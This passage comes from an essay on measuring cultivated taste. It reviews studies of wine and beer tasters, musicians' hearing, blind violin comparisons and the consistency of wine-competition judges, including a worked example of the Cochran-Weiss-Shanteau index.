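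Results on discrimination itself are mixed. Bende and Nordin asked 22 experts and 22 novices which of two samples of clove oil also contained lemon, and the experts could tell at much lower concentrations of lemon. The experts said they seldom encountered either smell at work. But in Poupon's experiment, the sommelier students did no better than untrained people on triangle tests with everyday odours, perhaps because they were early in their training.

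Spence (2020), in *Wine psychology*, describes a harder task, in which 41 novices, 30 intermediate tasters and 16 experts tasted six red wines blind. Three were made from single grape varieties and three were half-and-half blends of those wines. No group picked out the blends better than chance. The experts did poorly, but this is not quite a failure of discrimination, because a taster might notice that all six wines differ and still not know which differences come from blending.

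The clearest advantage is in perfumery. *The impact of expertise in olfaction* (Royet, Plailly and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison of 8 professional perfumers and flavourists with a trained panel of 10 women. Neither group could distinguish more than three or four components in a mixture, which may be a physiological limit. When the mixtures had only two or three components, the professionals made more hits and fewer false alarms. They were therefore more sensitive, because a different criterion alone would have moved both rates in the same direction.

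Comparisons like these depend on who counts as an expert. Some of Parr's first group of "novices" were wine and food students who drank wine regularly, which probably made the gap look smaller. Hayes and Pickering classified 111 of 331 wine drinkers as experts based on a questionnaire. These experts were more likely to be sensitive to PROP, a bitter substance that some people taste strongly for genetic reasons. If people with sensitive palates are drawn to wine, experts could outperform novices without having learned anything.

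Croijmans, Speed and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise Shapes Multimodal Imagery for Wine*, dealt with this problem by following 20 wine students and 37 other people for six months. The two groups began with equally vivid mental images of wine, and the students' images became more vivid during the course, which is good evidence that the course had an effect. However, the participants rated the vividness themselves, and Paul would probably also rate his mental image of Burgundy as very vivid.

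### Training people to taste

Training experiments are better evidence about causes because the researchers know what each group practised. In the late 1980s, Peron and Allen divided 40 novices who had trouble telling beers apart into four equal groups. One group learned definitions of beer-flavour terms, one got extra practice at tasting, one did both, and one did neither. Tasting practice helped on triangle tests and similarity ratings, but learning the vocabulary did not. Paul's six years of talking about wine therefore give little reason to think he can taste more.

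Words can help when people learn them together with the smell. Rabin trained 56 people in four groups and then gave them same-different tests with seven odours. The people who improved most had either learned a name for each of those odours or described them with a list of attributes. Another group had learned names for different odours, so practice at naming was apparently not enough. The likely difference from the beer experiment is that Rabin's participants had to find something in each smell to attach the name to.

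Even brief training can improve discrimination somewhat. In his other 1966 experiment, Walk gave 30 people 40 pairs of sips of white wine and asked whether the two sips in each pair were the same. Their last ten judgments were 9 per cent better than their first ten, with only 20 training trials in between.

Longer training does not guarantee a gain in sensitivity. Hong describes an experiment by Chollet and Valentin in which 16 people spent up to 32 hours learning to detect aromas added to beer. Correct identifications rose from 25 to 45 per cent, but correct rejections fell, so people became worse at recognising when an aroma was absent. The same thing happened to Paul with cork taint. As a rough check, if the task is treated as a yes-or-no question and correct rejections began at 90 per cent, a fall to about 77 per cent would leave sensitivity (d′) unchanged. The rise in correct identifications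 therefore cannot establish that real learning occurred, though some may well have.

In *Olfactory bulb volume and cortical thickness evolve during sommelier training*, Filiz, Poupon and colleagues (2022) followed 12 sommelier students through a much longer course, with 1,200 hours of classes over 18 months, and compared them with 13 students of other subjects. The olfactory bulb, the first relay for smell in the brain, grew only in the sommelier students. But they did not improve significantly at detecting, discriminating, identifying or remembering odours, while the comparison group, surprisingly, got better at detecting them.

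This result has two possible explanations. Most of the sommelier students took their first tests in the second month of the course, so any earlier gains would have gone unnoticed. The tests also used scented pens, mostly with everyday smells, and might have missed an improvement confined to the odours of particular wines. The researcher who measured the bulbs knew whose brain was being measured, which may have biased the measurements. Even if the bulbs did grow, that is evidence of a finer palate only if the students could also smell something they couldn't smell before.

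### How far the training carries over

In many of these experiments, people improved only on what they had practised. Tempere's team divided 32 wine experts into two groups of 16. One group sniffed diacetyl and the other sniffed linalool, which smells floral, for a minute two or three times a day. After a month, each group could detect its own compound at a lower concentration than before, but had not become more sensitive to the other compound. Both groups had practised sniffing and taken the same tests, so a general benefit from either cannot explain these results.

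Beer training can be just as specific. Chollet and Valentin compared ten people who had 72 hours of training with ten who had none. The trained group was better at telling apart the beers used in training, but not new beers. In a later experiment, even two years of training gave no advantage in telling new beers apart, and only a modest one in matching them. *Factors Affecting the Identification of Odours and Wines*, a thesis on novices, reports even more specific learning. Participants learned to label certain elements of wines correctly when added substances made those elements easier to smell, but did badly when they returned to the same wines without the additions.

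Some evidence suggests that training can carry over to other smells. Wang, Fernandes and Fjældstad (2021), in *Is perceptual learning generalisable in the chemical senses?*, tested 14 members of a university blind-tasting group before and after five weeks of training, along with 12 people who did not train. The tasters got better at discriminating odours they had not trained on. In an earlier analysis of the project, with slightly larger groups, the trained group gained 0.63 points on average and the untrained group lost 1.25. Two-thirds of the gap therefore came from the untrained group getting worse, which makes the result less impressive.

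The trained group in the final analysis was also better at identifying odours before and after the five weeks. If the researchers had tested people only at the end, they could easily have credited the course with an advantage the group already had.

Royet and colleagues describe the other finding, which came from an experiment without a course. People smelled one floral odorant for three and a half minutes and were then better at telling apart related odorants they had not smelled before. Learning may therefore transfer most easily between similar smells, though that would not explain Wang's result or the failures with new beers.

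Training in vision, hearing and touch has produced much larger gains in sensitivity than training in smell and taste. Spence and Wang think the difference is partly due to wine itself. People learn fastest when one feature changes at a time, but a glass of wine contains many odorants and the next bottle may not match the last. Spence and Wang also point out that the usual threshold tests present single compounds, whereas people learn to taste wine as a mixture. In an earlier trial, Wang and Prešern tested members of the Oxford blind-tasting society on what they had practised. After five weeks, the members judged a wine's acidity and grape variety more accurately.

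Marta's six years with Burgundy and its neighbours have probably made her better at telling those wines apart, and perhaps no others. If she did badly on a triangle test with two Rieslings, that would be little evidence against her taste in Burgundy. Choosing the wines is therefore an important part of designing the test.

### From noticing a difference to preferring one side

A convincing score on a triangle test establishes that the taster perceives some difference. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014) explain why in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*. A person who can tell two smells apart must be in a different perceptual state for each. By finding the smallest differences a person can notice, a researcher can map that person's whole range of smells, placing each by its relations to the others. The map becomes more detailed as the person's discrimination improves.

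Such a map does not show which smells are better. Two tasters can both detect the trace of leather in Hume's cask, yet one may prefer wine with it and the other wine without it. If a good discrimination score were evidence that the taster's preferred wine is better, their scores would be evidence that each wine is better than the other.

The difference a taster notices may also have nothing to do with the preference. Young and colleagues point out that people can discriminate accurately while believing they are guessing, so Marta could pass the test without knowing what she had noticed. *Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise* notes that experts who can tell wines apart may still let colour bias what they smell. Paul could recognise his Burgundy by a slight smokiness but like it because he drank it with his friends.

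Conditioning can improve discrimination. Royet and colleagues describe an experiment with pairs of odorants that have mirror-image molecules. People could not tell the two smells apart until the experimenters paired one of them with something unpleasant. Anyone who came to dislike that smell would have acquired both the dislike and the finer discrimination from the same procedure. Reward might have both effects on Paul. If his hosts compliment him only when he recognises the Burgundy, he has good reason to learn how it differs from other wines, and the compliments may also make him like it.

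Repetition alone can also help. In another experiment that Royet and colleagues review, people smelled unfamiliar odours in up to three sessions before a memory test. Those who had become familiar with the odours made fewer false alarms. Six years of drinking one Burgundy could likewise improve Paul's performance on a triangle test, which would lower the likelihood ratio for a pass.

A failure can be more informative if the test is long enough. Suppose Paul does 60 triangle tests with his Burgundy and a neighbouring wine and gets 20 right, which is the average score from guessing. If he still gives the Burgundy 95 points and the other wine 85 whenever he can see the labels, flavour is very unlikely to explain the ten-point gap. He might object that the Burgundy shows its quality only over a whole evening, and a test of small sips could miss that. The experimenter could test this by serving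 whole glasses on separate nights, with the labels still hidden.

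## Trained hearing in music

Sound is easier to control than wine. An experimenter can repeat a tone exactly, or hire six professionals to play the same page of music on the same instrument. Under these conditions, musicians have shown a much clearer advantage over untrained people than wine experts have. But leading violinists have been unable to tell a Stradivarius from a new violin when they played without seeing the instruments.

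### Pitch

A basic test of a musical ear measures the smallest difference in pitch a person can hear. The listener hears two tones and says which is higher. A computer narrows the difference after correct answers and widens it after mistakes, until the difference settles near the listener's limit. As in the triangle test, the listener has to choose, so the result hardly depends on how sure they must be before reporting a difference.

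Micheyl, Delhommeau and colleagues (2006), in *Influence of musical and psychoacoustical training on pitch discrimination*, measured the smallest pitch difference that 30 classical musicians and 30 non-musicians could hear. The non-musicians' thresholds were on average more than six times larger. If a musician could just tell 440 hertz from 441, a typical non-musician would need a second tone above 446. After two hours of practice, the non-musicians' thresholds were still about four times larger. The musicians hardly improved, probably because they were already close to the human limit.

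As with wine experts, the musicians may have had sharper senses to begin with, so a second experiment is more informative about causes. Eight other non-musicians practised telling pitches apart for 14 hours, and their thresholds became as small as the musicians' after four to eight hours. Micheyl notes that people vary a lot in both their starting point and their improvement, but an average beginner can reach a classical musician's pitch threshold through practice that involves no music.

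A small threshold is reasonable evidence of musical training as long as nobody prepares for the test, but it becomes much weaker evidence once people know that the result counts. If Paul loved Brahms instead of Burgundy, he could practice for a day with headphones and a tone generator, pass the test, and understand the symphonies no better than before.

The musicians' advantage is also narrow. *Long-Term Musical Training Alters Auditory Cortical Activity to the Frequency Change* reports that musicians had lower thresholds than non-musicians in quiet, but not against background noise. In *Speech perception is similar for musicians and non-musicians*, musicians were better at discriminating pitch and detecting tiny differences in when a sound reached each ear, but they understood speech no better. Non-musicians also have years of practice at following speech in noisy places, so musical training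 may add little.

### Telling performers apart

Much of a musician's training concerns things that a pitch threshold does not measure, such as how a player shapes a phrase. Koren and Gingras (2014), in *Perceiving individuality in harpsichord performance*, tested whether listeners could recognise the playing of people they had never heard before. Six professional harpsichordists each made two recordings of a rondo by Couperin and two of a variation by Frescobaldi, which gave 24 excerpts lasting 8 to 15 seconds. Twenty musicians and 20 non-musicians sorted the excerpts into six boxes, one for each performer, listening as often as they liked. They knew that each box should contain two excerpts of each piece.

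Of the 40 listeners, 39 scored better than chance, whereas only about half would have if they had sorted at random. Individually, 26 did significantly better than chance, compared with about two expected by luck. These were 17 of the 20 musicians and nine of the 20 non-musicians.

The performers played the same notes on the same harpsichord with the same stop, so a fine ear for pitch could not have helped listeners. A harpsichord also gives the player almost no control over tone colour and little over loudness. Listeners therefore had to rely almost entirely on timing and touch, including how fast the performer played, whether successive notes overlapped, and how far apart in time the notes of a chord sounded.

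Some of this sorting hardly required a sense of style, because a performer tends to play the same piece at much the same speed both times, and a listener could have paired some of the recordings by tempo alone. It was harder to match a performer's recording of Couperin to the same performer's recording of Frescobaldi, and only the musicians did this slightly better than chance.

Speed could even mislead listeners. The slowest player of the Couperin took the Frescobaldi at an average pace, and someone else was slowest in that piece, after playing the Couperin at an average pace. Matching the slowest performances would therefore have paired two different people. To match the performers correctly, listeners had to notice habits that a player kept in both pieces, such as one performer's tendency to spread the notes of a chord widely.

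Sorting performers is a better marker of cultivation than a pitch threshold, because nobody could pass just by hearing one favourite recording many times. But it measures only what people perceive. Koren and Gingras did not ask which performers the listeners preferred. The listeners also recognised prize-winners no more accurately than other performers, although an earlier experiment with organists had found that prize-winners were recognised more accurately.

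An experimenter could test taste more directly by asking listeners to choose their favourite performance of each piece, without naming the performers. If a listener kept choosing the same performer, the preference would probably depend on something in the playing. But it could still be a conditioned liking for a style of playing the listener grew up with.

### Does training change what people enjoy?

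Researchers can use chords to measure both what listeners hear and what they like. Western listeners usually find some combinations of notes pleasant, such as the octave and the fifth, and call them consonant. They find others, such as the tritone, less pleasant and call them dissonant. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz attributed dissonance to roughness, the rapid beating between close frequencies. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist of the same period, thought consonant notes are pleasant because they fuse and sound almost like one note.

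McLachlan, Marco and colleagues (2013), in *Consonance and pitch*, found evidence against both theories and proposed that consonance depends partly on the listener's skill. Listeners tried to match the pitches of the notes in various chords. The more errors they made with a chord, the more dissonant it sounded to them. They made fewer errors with familiar chords, and people with more musical training made fewer errors overall. McLachlan and colleagues infer that listeners use their memory of a chord to pick out its notes, and that the chord sounds unpleasant when they can't.

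The researchers then trained non-musicians to match the pitches in a random selection of two-note chords. After ten sessions, the listeners rated the chords they had learned as less dissonant than the others, regardless of tuning.

This could be a small case of cultivated taste, in which the listeners learned to hear the separate notes in a chord and found it more agreeable as a result. But ten sessions of practice would also have made the chords familiar, so mere exposure could explain the change. Researchers could test this by playing the same chords equally often to a second group with an unrelated task, such as listening for a wobbling note. If that group came to find the chords just as agreeable, learning to match the pitches would have added nothing to the effect of exposure.

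The two explanations may also overlap. On McLachlan's theory, familiarity supplies the memory that helps people hear the notes. If the chord became more agreeable for that reason, the change would be cultivation, even if repetition alone caused it. But the change would have little to do with the chord's quality, since the training worked on randomly chosen chords regardless of their tuning.

Comparisons between cultures give more support to familiarity, at least as an explanation of the ordinary Western preference for consonance. In *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations*, McPherson, Dolan and colleagues (2020) tested 28 non-musicians from Boston and 31 Tsimane'. The Tsimane' are an Amazonian people in Bolivia who have had little contact with Western music and seldom make music in groups. Participants heard two notes together and said whether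 they heard one sound or two. Both groups were more likely to mistake consonant pairs for a single sound, but only the Boston group rated the consonant pairs as more pleasant.

The Tsimane' preferred laughter to gasps and smooth tones to rough ones, so they understood the rating task. They evidently heard a difference between consonant and dissonant pairs but preferred neither.

McPherson and colleagues also tested 100 Western non-musicians online. Those who fused consonant notes most strongly did not like consonance more than others did, with a correlation of 0.01. The measurements were reliable enough that a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of about 0.65. They suggest that Westerners may like these intervals because they are used to them, and may then, by association, come to like other sounds that resemble them. That would be mere exposure followed by something close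 to evaluative conditioning.

Some of the response to dissonance may still be universal. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* notes that a preference can vary with exposure to Western music and still have a shared biological basis. Both groups in McPherson's experiment disliked roughness. *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* reports that culture changes what people say about rough intervals without removing an automatic aversion to them.

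Musicians tend to like consonance more than other people do. According to *Effects of age on psychophysical measures of auditory temporal processing*, the preference grows with years of musical experience, and differences in hearing loss or cognitive ability do not explain this. Musicians may hear the relations between notes more clearly, or they may have heard consonant chords more often. *Is Harmonicity a Misnomer for Cultural Familiarity in Consonance Preferences?* favours the second explanation, familiarity. It also notes that musical training affects the ratings people give, but experiments on brain responses and reaction times have not found the same effect. Musicians might therefore rate consonance higher partly because they have learned which chords they are supposed to find pleasant.

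That cannot be the whole explanation, because training sometimes turns people away from the most consonant chords. *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* describes one study in which people with more training got less pleasure from simple chords, and another in which musically sophisticated listeners were better at distinguishing a chord's roughness from its pleasantness. A listener who hears the roughness and still enjoys the chord is not just following textbook rules of harmony. But the same paper describes a study in which training had no effect on chord ratings. Repetition does not reliably produce liking either. *The Behavioural Economics of Music* (Anglada-Tort, Masters and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment in which repetition raised liking for familiar pop music but not for less familiar classical music.

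### Old violins and new

Many violinists believe that instruments by Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù", who worked in Cremona in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, sound better than any others. Some people also claim that a musician can tell at once whether a violin is old or new. This second claim is unusually easy to check, because a violin's age does not depend on anyone's taste.

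Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2012), in *Preferences among old and new violins*, tested 21 experienced violinists during an international competition in Indianapolis. They used three new violins and three old ones, two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri. Together, the old violins were worth about $10 million, roughly 100 times as much as the new ones. The violinists wore darkened goggles in a dim hotel room, and a dab of scent on each instrument hid any distinctive smell. The researcher who handed them the violins did not know which was which.

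After 20 minutes with all six violins, 13 of the violinists chose a new one to take home, and eight of them picked the same one. One of the Stradivaris was chosen by only one player, and six volunteered that it was their least favourite. When the researchers asked players about the origin of their chosen violin, three guessed correctly, seven guessed wrongly and seven said they had no idea.

These preferences were clearer in the group than in individuals. Earlier in the session, the violinists had compared the instruments in pairs, with a minute on each, and one pair was repeated without their knowing. Only 11 of the 21 made the same choice both times, about what chance would produce. The violins may have been too similar in quality, or a minute may have been too short. *Effect of Bow Camber and Mass Distribution on Violinists' Preferences and Performance* found a similar pattern. All but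 one of the violinists gave their lowest rating to the same curvature, yet their ratings of an identical bow differed by an average of 1.4 points out of 10 between trials. The average ratings of the best and worst curvatures differed by only 0.7.

Critics of the Indianapolis test objected that it took place in a hotel room. "You don't test a Ferrari in a parking lot," one violinist said, according to Yong (2014) in *Stradivarius Violins Aren't Better Than New Ones*. Fritz's team therefore arranged a larger test near Paris, described in *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014). Ten well-known soloists tried 12 violins in two 75-minute sessions, one in a rehearsal room and one in a 300-seat concert hall. Six of the ten chose a new violin to replace their own on an imaginary tour.

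The soloists also made 69 guesses about the violins' age. In *Stradivari in Paris*, Joseph Curtin, a violin maker and one of the researchers, counts 33 right, 31 wrong and five too vague to classify. Pacific Standard's *Study Casts Doubt on Superiority of Stradivarius Violins* reports 31 right and 33 wrong, but either result is about what chance would produce.

Audiences did no better. In Fritz, Curtin and colleagues' *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (2017), listeners near Paris heard seven soloists play their own instruments, and 122 of their 273 guesses about age (44.7 per cent) were correct. Some of the errors were systematic. Curtin reports that about 84 per cent of the audience thought the first violin, an old one, was new, and about 76 per cent thought the second, a new one, was old. They had apparently heard similar things and drawn the same wrong conclusion, perhaps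 because they shared an idea of what an old violin sounds like.

In New York, 82 listeners generally preferred new violins to Stradivaris, and the soloists' preferences matched the audience's in almost 90 per cent of comparisons. That figure comes from only two soloists, who may have played better on the violins they liked, but it is still some evidence that players and listeners were responding to the sound.

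The evidence that people cannot tell old violins from new is stronger than the evidence that the old ones are no better. For the Indianapolis test, the researchers picked the new violins that impressed them most, while the owners of the old ones would not let even the strings be changed. Curtin, who sells new violins, also had an interest in the outcome. The Paris team addressed some of these problems by choosing both sets in blind trials and having experts adjust the old instruments. But the favourite new violin in Paris was also the loudest of those the soloists rated. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* criticises live tests for failing to match loudness and for relying on listeners' memory. It cites blind tests with recordings, in which listeners could switch freely between instruments and Stradivaris did better.

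Laurie Niles, a violinist who took part in the Indianapolis test, raises a different objection in *Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* (2014). At the end of a tiring session, the Paris soloists had 30 seconds with each violin to guess its age, whereas players say that an old Italian instrument can take years to learn. The test fairly checks the claim that a musician can tell an old violin from a new one at once, but it gives little evidence about what a violinist might discover over five years with a Stradivarius.

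During those years, however, the player would know which violin they were playing. According to Yong, the violin maker Sam Zygmuntowicz suggested that a player who gets a poor sound from a famous old violin will blame their own technique and keep experimenting, but will blame a new violin and give up sooner. The old violin's reputation would then improve its sound by making the player work harder. Another Indianapolis participant, John Soloninka, later played a Stradivarius knowing what it was and found it amazing. Fritz had him try again blind that day, and he felt the same "magic" with new violins and preferred one of them.

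The tests undermine the claim that experts can recognise an old Italian violin by its sound in a short trial. They also cast doubt on players' claims to love a particular Stradivarius for a tone that only age can produce. Violinists may still be able to tell one violin from another by ear, and their preferences may still depend partly on the sound. A soloist may have a highly cultivated ear for phrasing and a largely conditioned preference for violins from Cremona, so her passing the harpsichord test would be little reason to trust her opinion of a violin whose label she has seen.

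## Stability: whether wine judges repeat their own scores

In the Indianapolis violin test, only 11 of the 21 players made the same choice when they compared one pair of instruments a second time. Wine judges have faced tests like this far more often. The usual method is the blind replicate, in which a judge unknowingly receives the same wine again. This method can test consistency without anyone knowing what score the wine deserves. If a judge gives it Gold at ten o'clock and Bronze at eleven, at least one of the scores must depend on something other than the wine.

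Most wine judges repeat their scores more closely than chance would predict, but not closely enough for one judge's medal to mean very much.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Much of the evidence exists because of Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owned a winery in Fieldbrook, California. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he began to wonder how wines like his could win a gold medal at one competition and do badly at others. He persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's wine competition to let him test the judges.

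*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports results for 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 judges each year. The judges worked in panels of four. Each panel received a flight (a set to taste in one session) of 30 wines, some of which appeared three times. All three glasses came from the same bottle, so a difference between bottles, such as a bad cork, could not explain why a judge scored them differently.

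About 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal band. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine scores that ranged from Bronze to Gold or wider. Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance on every panel and concluded that only about half the panels gave awards that depended solely on the quality of the wine.

Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, probably partly because a serious fault is hard to miss. The scale may also contribute, because a judge who has given a wine no award cannot rate it any lower the next time.

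Keeping only the consistent 10 per cent of judges would probably not make the judging more consistent the following year. Hodgson compared 26 judges from one year to the next and found a correlation of −0.01 between their consistency in the two years, so a judge who did well one year was no more likely than the others to do well the next.

Luck alone could produce that pattern. If 65 judges were all equally good, and each had a one in ten chance of keeping every score within a band, about six or seven would manage it each year, and they would mostly be different people each time. The result shows that a single good year shouldn't count as a qualification, but it doesn't prove that the judges were equally good. With only 26 of them, the underlying correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4, and a handful of repeated wines gives a very rough measure of anyone's consistency.

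### Larger and later tests

An Australian study, Gawel and Godden's *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (2008), had many more tasters and found rather better results. It used scores collected over 15 years from 571 people who took an advanced course at the Australian Wine Research Institute. Three-quarters were winemakers, and the rest were traders, researchers and journalists. They scored large flights of familiar styles out of 20, and some of the wines appeared twice. The tasters knew they were being assessed, but not which wines were used to check their consistency.

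A taster can change her scores while keeping the wines in the same order and the same distance apart. If she gives three wines 14, 16 and 18, and an hour later gives them 16, 18 and 20, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly even though every score has risen by two points. Gawel and Godden therefore measured the correlation and the size of the differences separately. They also counted how often both scores for a wine fell in the same quality category, since a two-point change may or may not move a wine into another category.

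Two-thirds of the tasters had a statistically significant correlation between their two sets of scores for red wines, but only half did for whites. Most were consistent by the second measure, with agreement on the category ranging from moderate to very high. They mostly did this while giving different wines clearly different scores, so their consistency did not come just from keeping scores near the middle of the scale. Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters may have done better with reds because they could use the depth of colour as a cue to quality. If so, their consistency with reds came partly from judging the wines by sight.

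These results look better than Hodgson's partly because the tests differ. A taster who scores three glasses of the same wine instead of two has three pairs of scores that could disagree rather than one. A "significant" correlation is also only one that is unlikely to be zero, which is a much lower standard than keeping every score within one medal band. The Australian tasters' performance did not change systematically over the 15 years, but this presumably compares people who took the course at different times, so it does not show whether individual tasters become more consistent with experience.

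Hodgson later tried to turn his method into a test for judges. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013), he and Jing Cao assume that an expert will give the same wine similar scores each time. They vary how many adjacent awards count as "similar" and calculate how likely a judge would be to pass each version of the test by chance.

The correction for chance matters, especially when the examiner accepts near matches. With four possible awards (none, Bronze, Silver and Gold), a judge who picks at random will give all three glasses in a triplicate the same award only one time in 16. If the examiner also accepts scores that spread over two neighbouring awards, 22 of the 64 possible combinations pass, or about 34 per cent. One triplicate would therefore be a weak test under the lenient rule, but four would be a reasonable one, since a random judge would pass them all only about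 1.4 per cent of the time.

Few judges passed when Hodgson and Cao applied their test to the results of a major competition. Many who failed had extensive experience in the wine industry, so such experience is poor evidence that a judge can repeat a score. Hodgson and Cao question whether competitions can give reliable recommendations at all.

Jeffrey Bodington, an analyst who has published a series of papers on wine ratings, reports somewhat more favorable results. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017) examines four tastings and finds that judges tend to give replicates closer ratings than chance would produce. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and about two-thirds within two ranks.

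The State Fair has used a scale with ten categories: no award, then minus, plain and plus versions of Bronze, Silver and Gold. *A maximum entropy estimate of uncertainty about a wine rating* (Bodington, 2023) reports that when a judge rates the same wine repeatedly within a flight, the standard deviation averages about 1.3 of these categories. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a wine that a judge rates plain Silver on average will fall outside the three Silver categories about one time in four, and three glasses of it will all get some kind of Silver only about 42 per cent of the time.

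Golds seem especially hard to repeat. Bodington (2024), in *Context and cross-section data improve analyses of wine ratings*, looked at 557 State Fair triplicates in which the judge had given at least one Gold. The ratings in those triplicates had an average rank of only 5.0, with a standard deviation of 3.1. A plain Gold ranks ninth on the ten-category scale, so the judges must often have rated other glasses of the same wine far lower. Some of this is a selection effect, because choosing triplicates by a high rating also picks up flukes, but publicity for medal-winning wines involves the same selection.

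Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, could not distinguish the ratings of about 10 per cent of 54 judges from random ones. He tested this by correlating judges' ratings with those of their colleagues, so that 10 per cent could include a judge whose opinions were steady but unusual.

### How much of a score comes from the wine

Wine judges appear less consistent than other professionals. Robert Ashton's *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012) puts their average reliability at 0.50, where 1 would mean perfect repetition, while the averages in six other fields of professional judgment range from 0.70 to 0.91.

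That comparison is partly unfair to the judges. Reliability depends on how steady a judge is and also on how much the wines differ:

reliability = variance between wines / (variance between wines + variance between repeats)

The first variance measures how much the judge's long-run average scores differ between wines. The second measures how much her scores for the same wine vary. If her repeated ratings of a wine have a standard deviation of 1.3 categories, as in Bodington's estimate, and her long-run averages for the wines also have a standard deviation of 1.3, her reliability is 0.50. With a set of wines whose averages are spread twice as widely, her reliability rises to 0.80, even though her repeated ratings of each wine vary as much as before.

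Few producers pay to enter a wine they think is bad, so competition wines are probably more alike than the cases some other professionals assess. This could explain much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. To reach 0.91 with the same variation between repeat scores, the judge would need wines that differed more than three times as much.

A reliability of 0.50 also limits how closely the judge's scores can correlate with any fixed property of the wine, whether its chemistry or its "true quality", if there is such a thing. Only half of the variation in her scores comes from anything that stays the same when she tastes the wine again. The highest correlation a single score could have with a fixed property is the square root of the reliability, here about 0.71.

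The obvious remedy is to taste each wine more than once. If the errors are independent, averaging three separate tastings by this judge would give a reliability of 0.75. Competitions seldom have time for that, so they average the scores of several judges instead. Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores made the results more consistent for red wines, though the improvement was less clear for whites.

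Some of the variation may not be the judge's fault. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, points out that a replicate can taste different because of the wine before it, a tired palate, a change in temperature or time in an open glass. Judges have told him that they are tempted to score a dry, acidic wine highly when it follows several sweeter, more alcoholic ones, because it is so refreshing. A judge who does this may be accurately describing an experience that a buyer of the bottle won't have.

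Scoring habits add to the problem. International rules set the thresholds for Bronze, Silver and Gold at 80, 85 and 90 points, and in a set of 8,400 ratings, scores clustered just below those thresholds. Some judges apparently choose a medal first and a number afterwards. Others reportedly score the first wine and then score the rest relative to it, so an early mistake would affect the whole flight.

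So when a judge gives the same wine a different score the second time, that is better evidence against the score than against the judge. Marta might be very inconsistent by the twenty-fifth wine of a flight but quite steady over three Burgundies at her own table. An experimenter deciding whether her taste is cultivated would want the result from her table, while someone deciding whether to trust a competition medal needs the result from the flight.

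### Discrimination divided by inconsistency

Stability has one embarrassing weakness as a marker, which is that anyone can achieve it by giving every wine the same score. Psychologists have proposed an index that closes this loophole. *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), by David Weiss and James Shanteau, argues that an expert must do two things: respond differently to different items, and treat similar items alike. Weiss and Shanteau combine them in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS:

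CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For numerical scores, discrimination is usually the mean square between items, and inconsistency is the mean square within repeats of the same item. If a judge tastes *k* wines *n* times each, the calculation goes as follows:

- Between wines: take each wine's average score, subtract the judge's overall average, and square the result. Add up these squares, multiply by *n* and divide by *k* − 1.
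- Within wines: subtract each wine's average from each of its scores, and square the results. Add them all up and divide by *k*(*n* − 1).

Imagine that Marta and Paul each taste four wines three times, blind, and rate them from 1 to 10.

| Wine | Marta's scores | Her average | Paul's scores | His average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 7, 6, 6 | 6.33 |
| B | 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
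| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 6, 6, 7 | 6.33 |
| D | 6, 7, 5 | 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

Marta's overall average is 6. Her averages for the four wines differ from it by 2, 0, −2 and 0, and the squared differences add up to 8. Multiplying by three tastings and dividing by 3 gives a mean square between wines of 8. Within wines, the squared differences add up to 2 for A, 2 for B, 0 for C and 2 for D, for a total of 6. Dividing by 8 gives a mean square within wines of 0.75. Her CWS is 8/0.75, or about 10.7.

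Paul repeats his scores more closely than Marta does, with a mean square within wines of only 0.25, so he would beat her on a test of stability alone. But he hardly separates the wines. His mean square between them is about 0.08, which gives him a CWS of only 0.33.

The ratio is the F statistic from an analysis of variance, so we can use the standard F test to allow for luck. A judge who ignored what was in the glass would usually get a ratio of around 1. Marta's ratio is well above 4.07, the value such a judge would exceed only 5 per cent of the time with four wines and three tastings of each.

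Real judges on the same panel can differ enormously. Hodgson prints the scores of one panel of four from 2008, which give index values of about 0.5, 0.07, 4.8 and 29.9. Only the last two pass the threshold. The wines evidently differed enough for one judge to distinguish them clearly, but two others who tasted the same wines showed no sign of being able to do so.

Subtracting 1 from the index and dividing the result by the index plus 2 gives a rough reliability for a single tasting. The judge with an index of 4.8 has a reliability of about 0.56, close to Ashton's average for wine. The judge with 29.9 has a reliability of about 0.91, which would be respectable in any of the other professions.

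But four wines are very few. If we treat them as a random sample, a 95 per cent interval for the third judge's underlying ratio runs from about 0.9 to 70, and the fourth judge's from about 5.5 to more than 400. These intervals overlap, so we can't confidently say that the fourth judge is better than the third. The choice of wines also matters. If the four differed mainly in oak, a judge who cared about oak would separate them easily, while one who cared about acidity might score them all about the same. Given Hodgson's year-to-year correlation, the ranking could easily change at the next competition.

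### Checking the index where answers exist

Weiss and Shanteau showed that their index could distinguish experts from non-experts in two studies. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* applies it to three earlier studies of experts, including one of auditors. The problem with these demonstrations is that someone must already know who the experts are. Kivy raised much the same objection to Hume's true judges.

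Psychologists can test the index on tasks that have correct answers. They calculate it without using those answers, then check whether it ranks people in the same order as their accuracy does.

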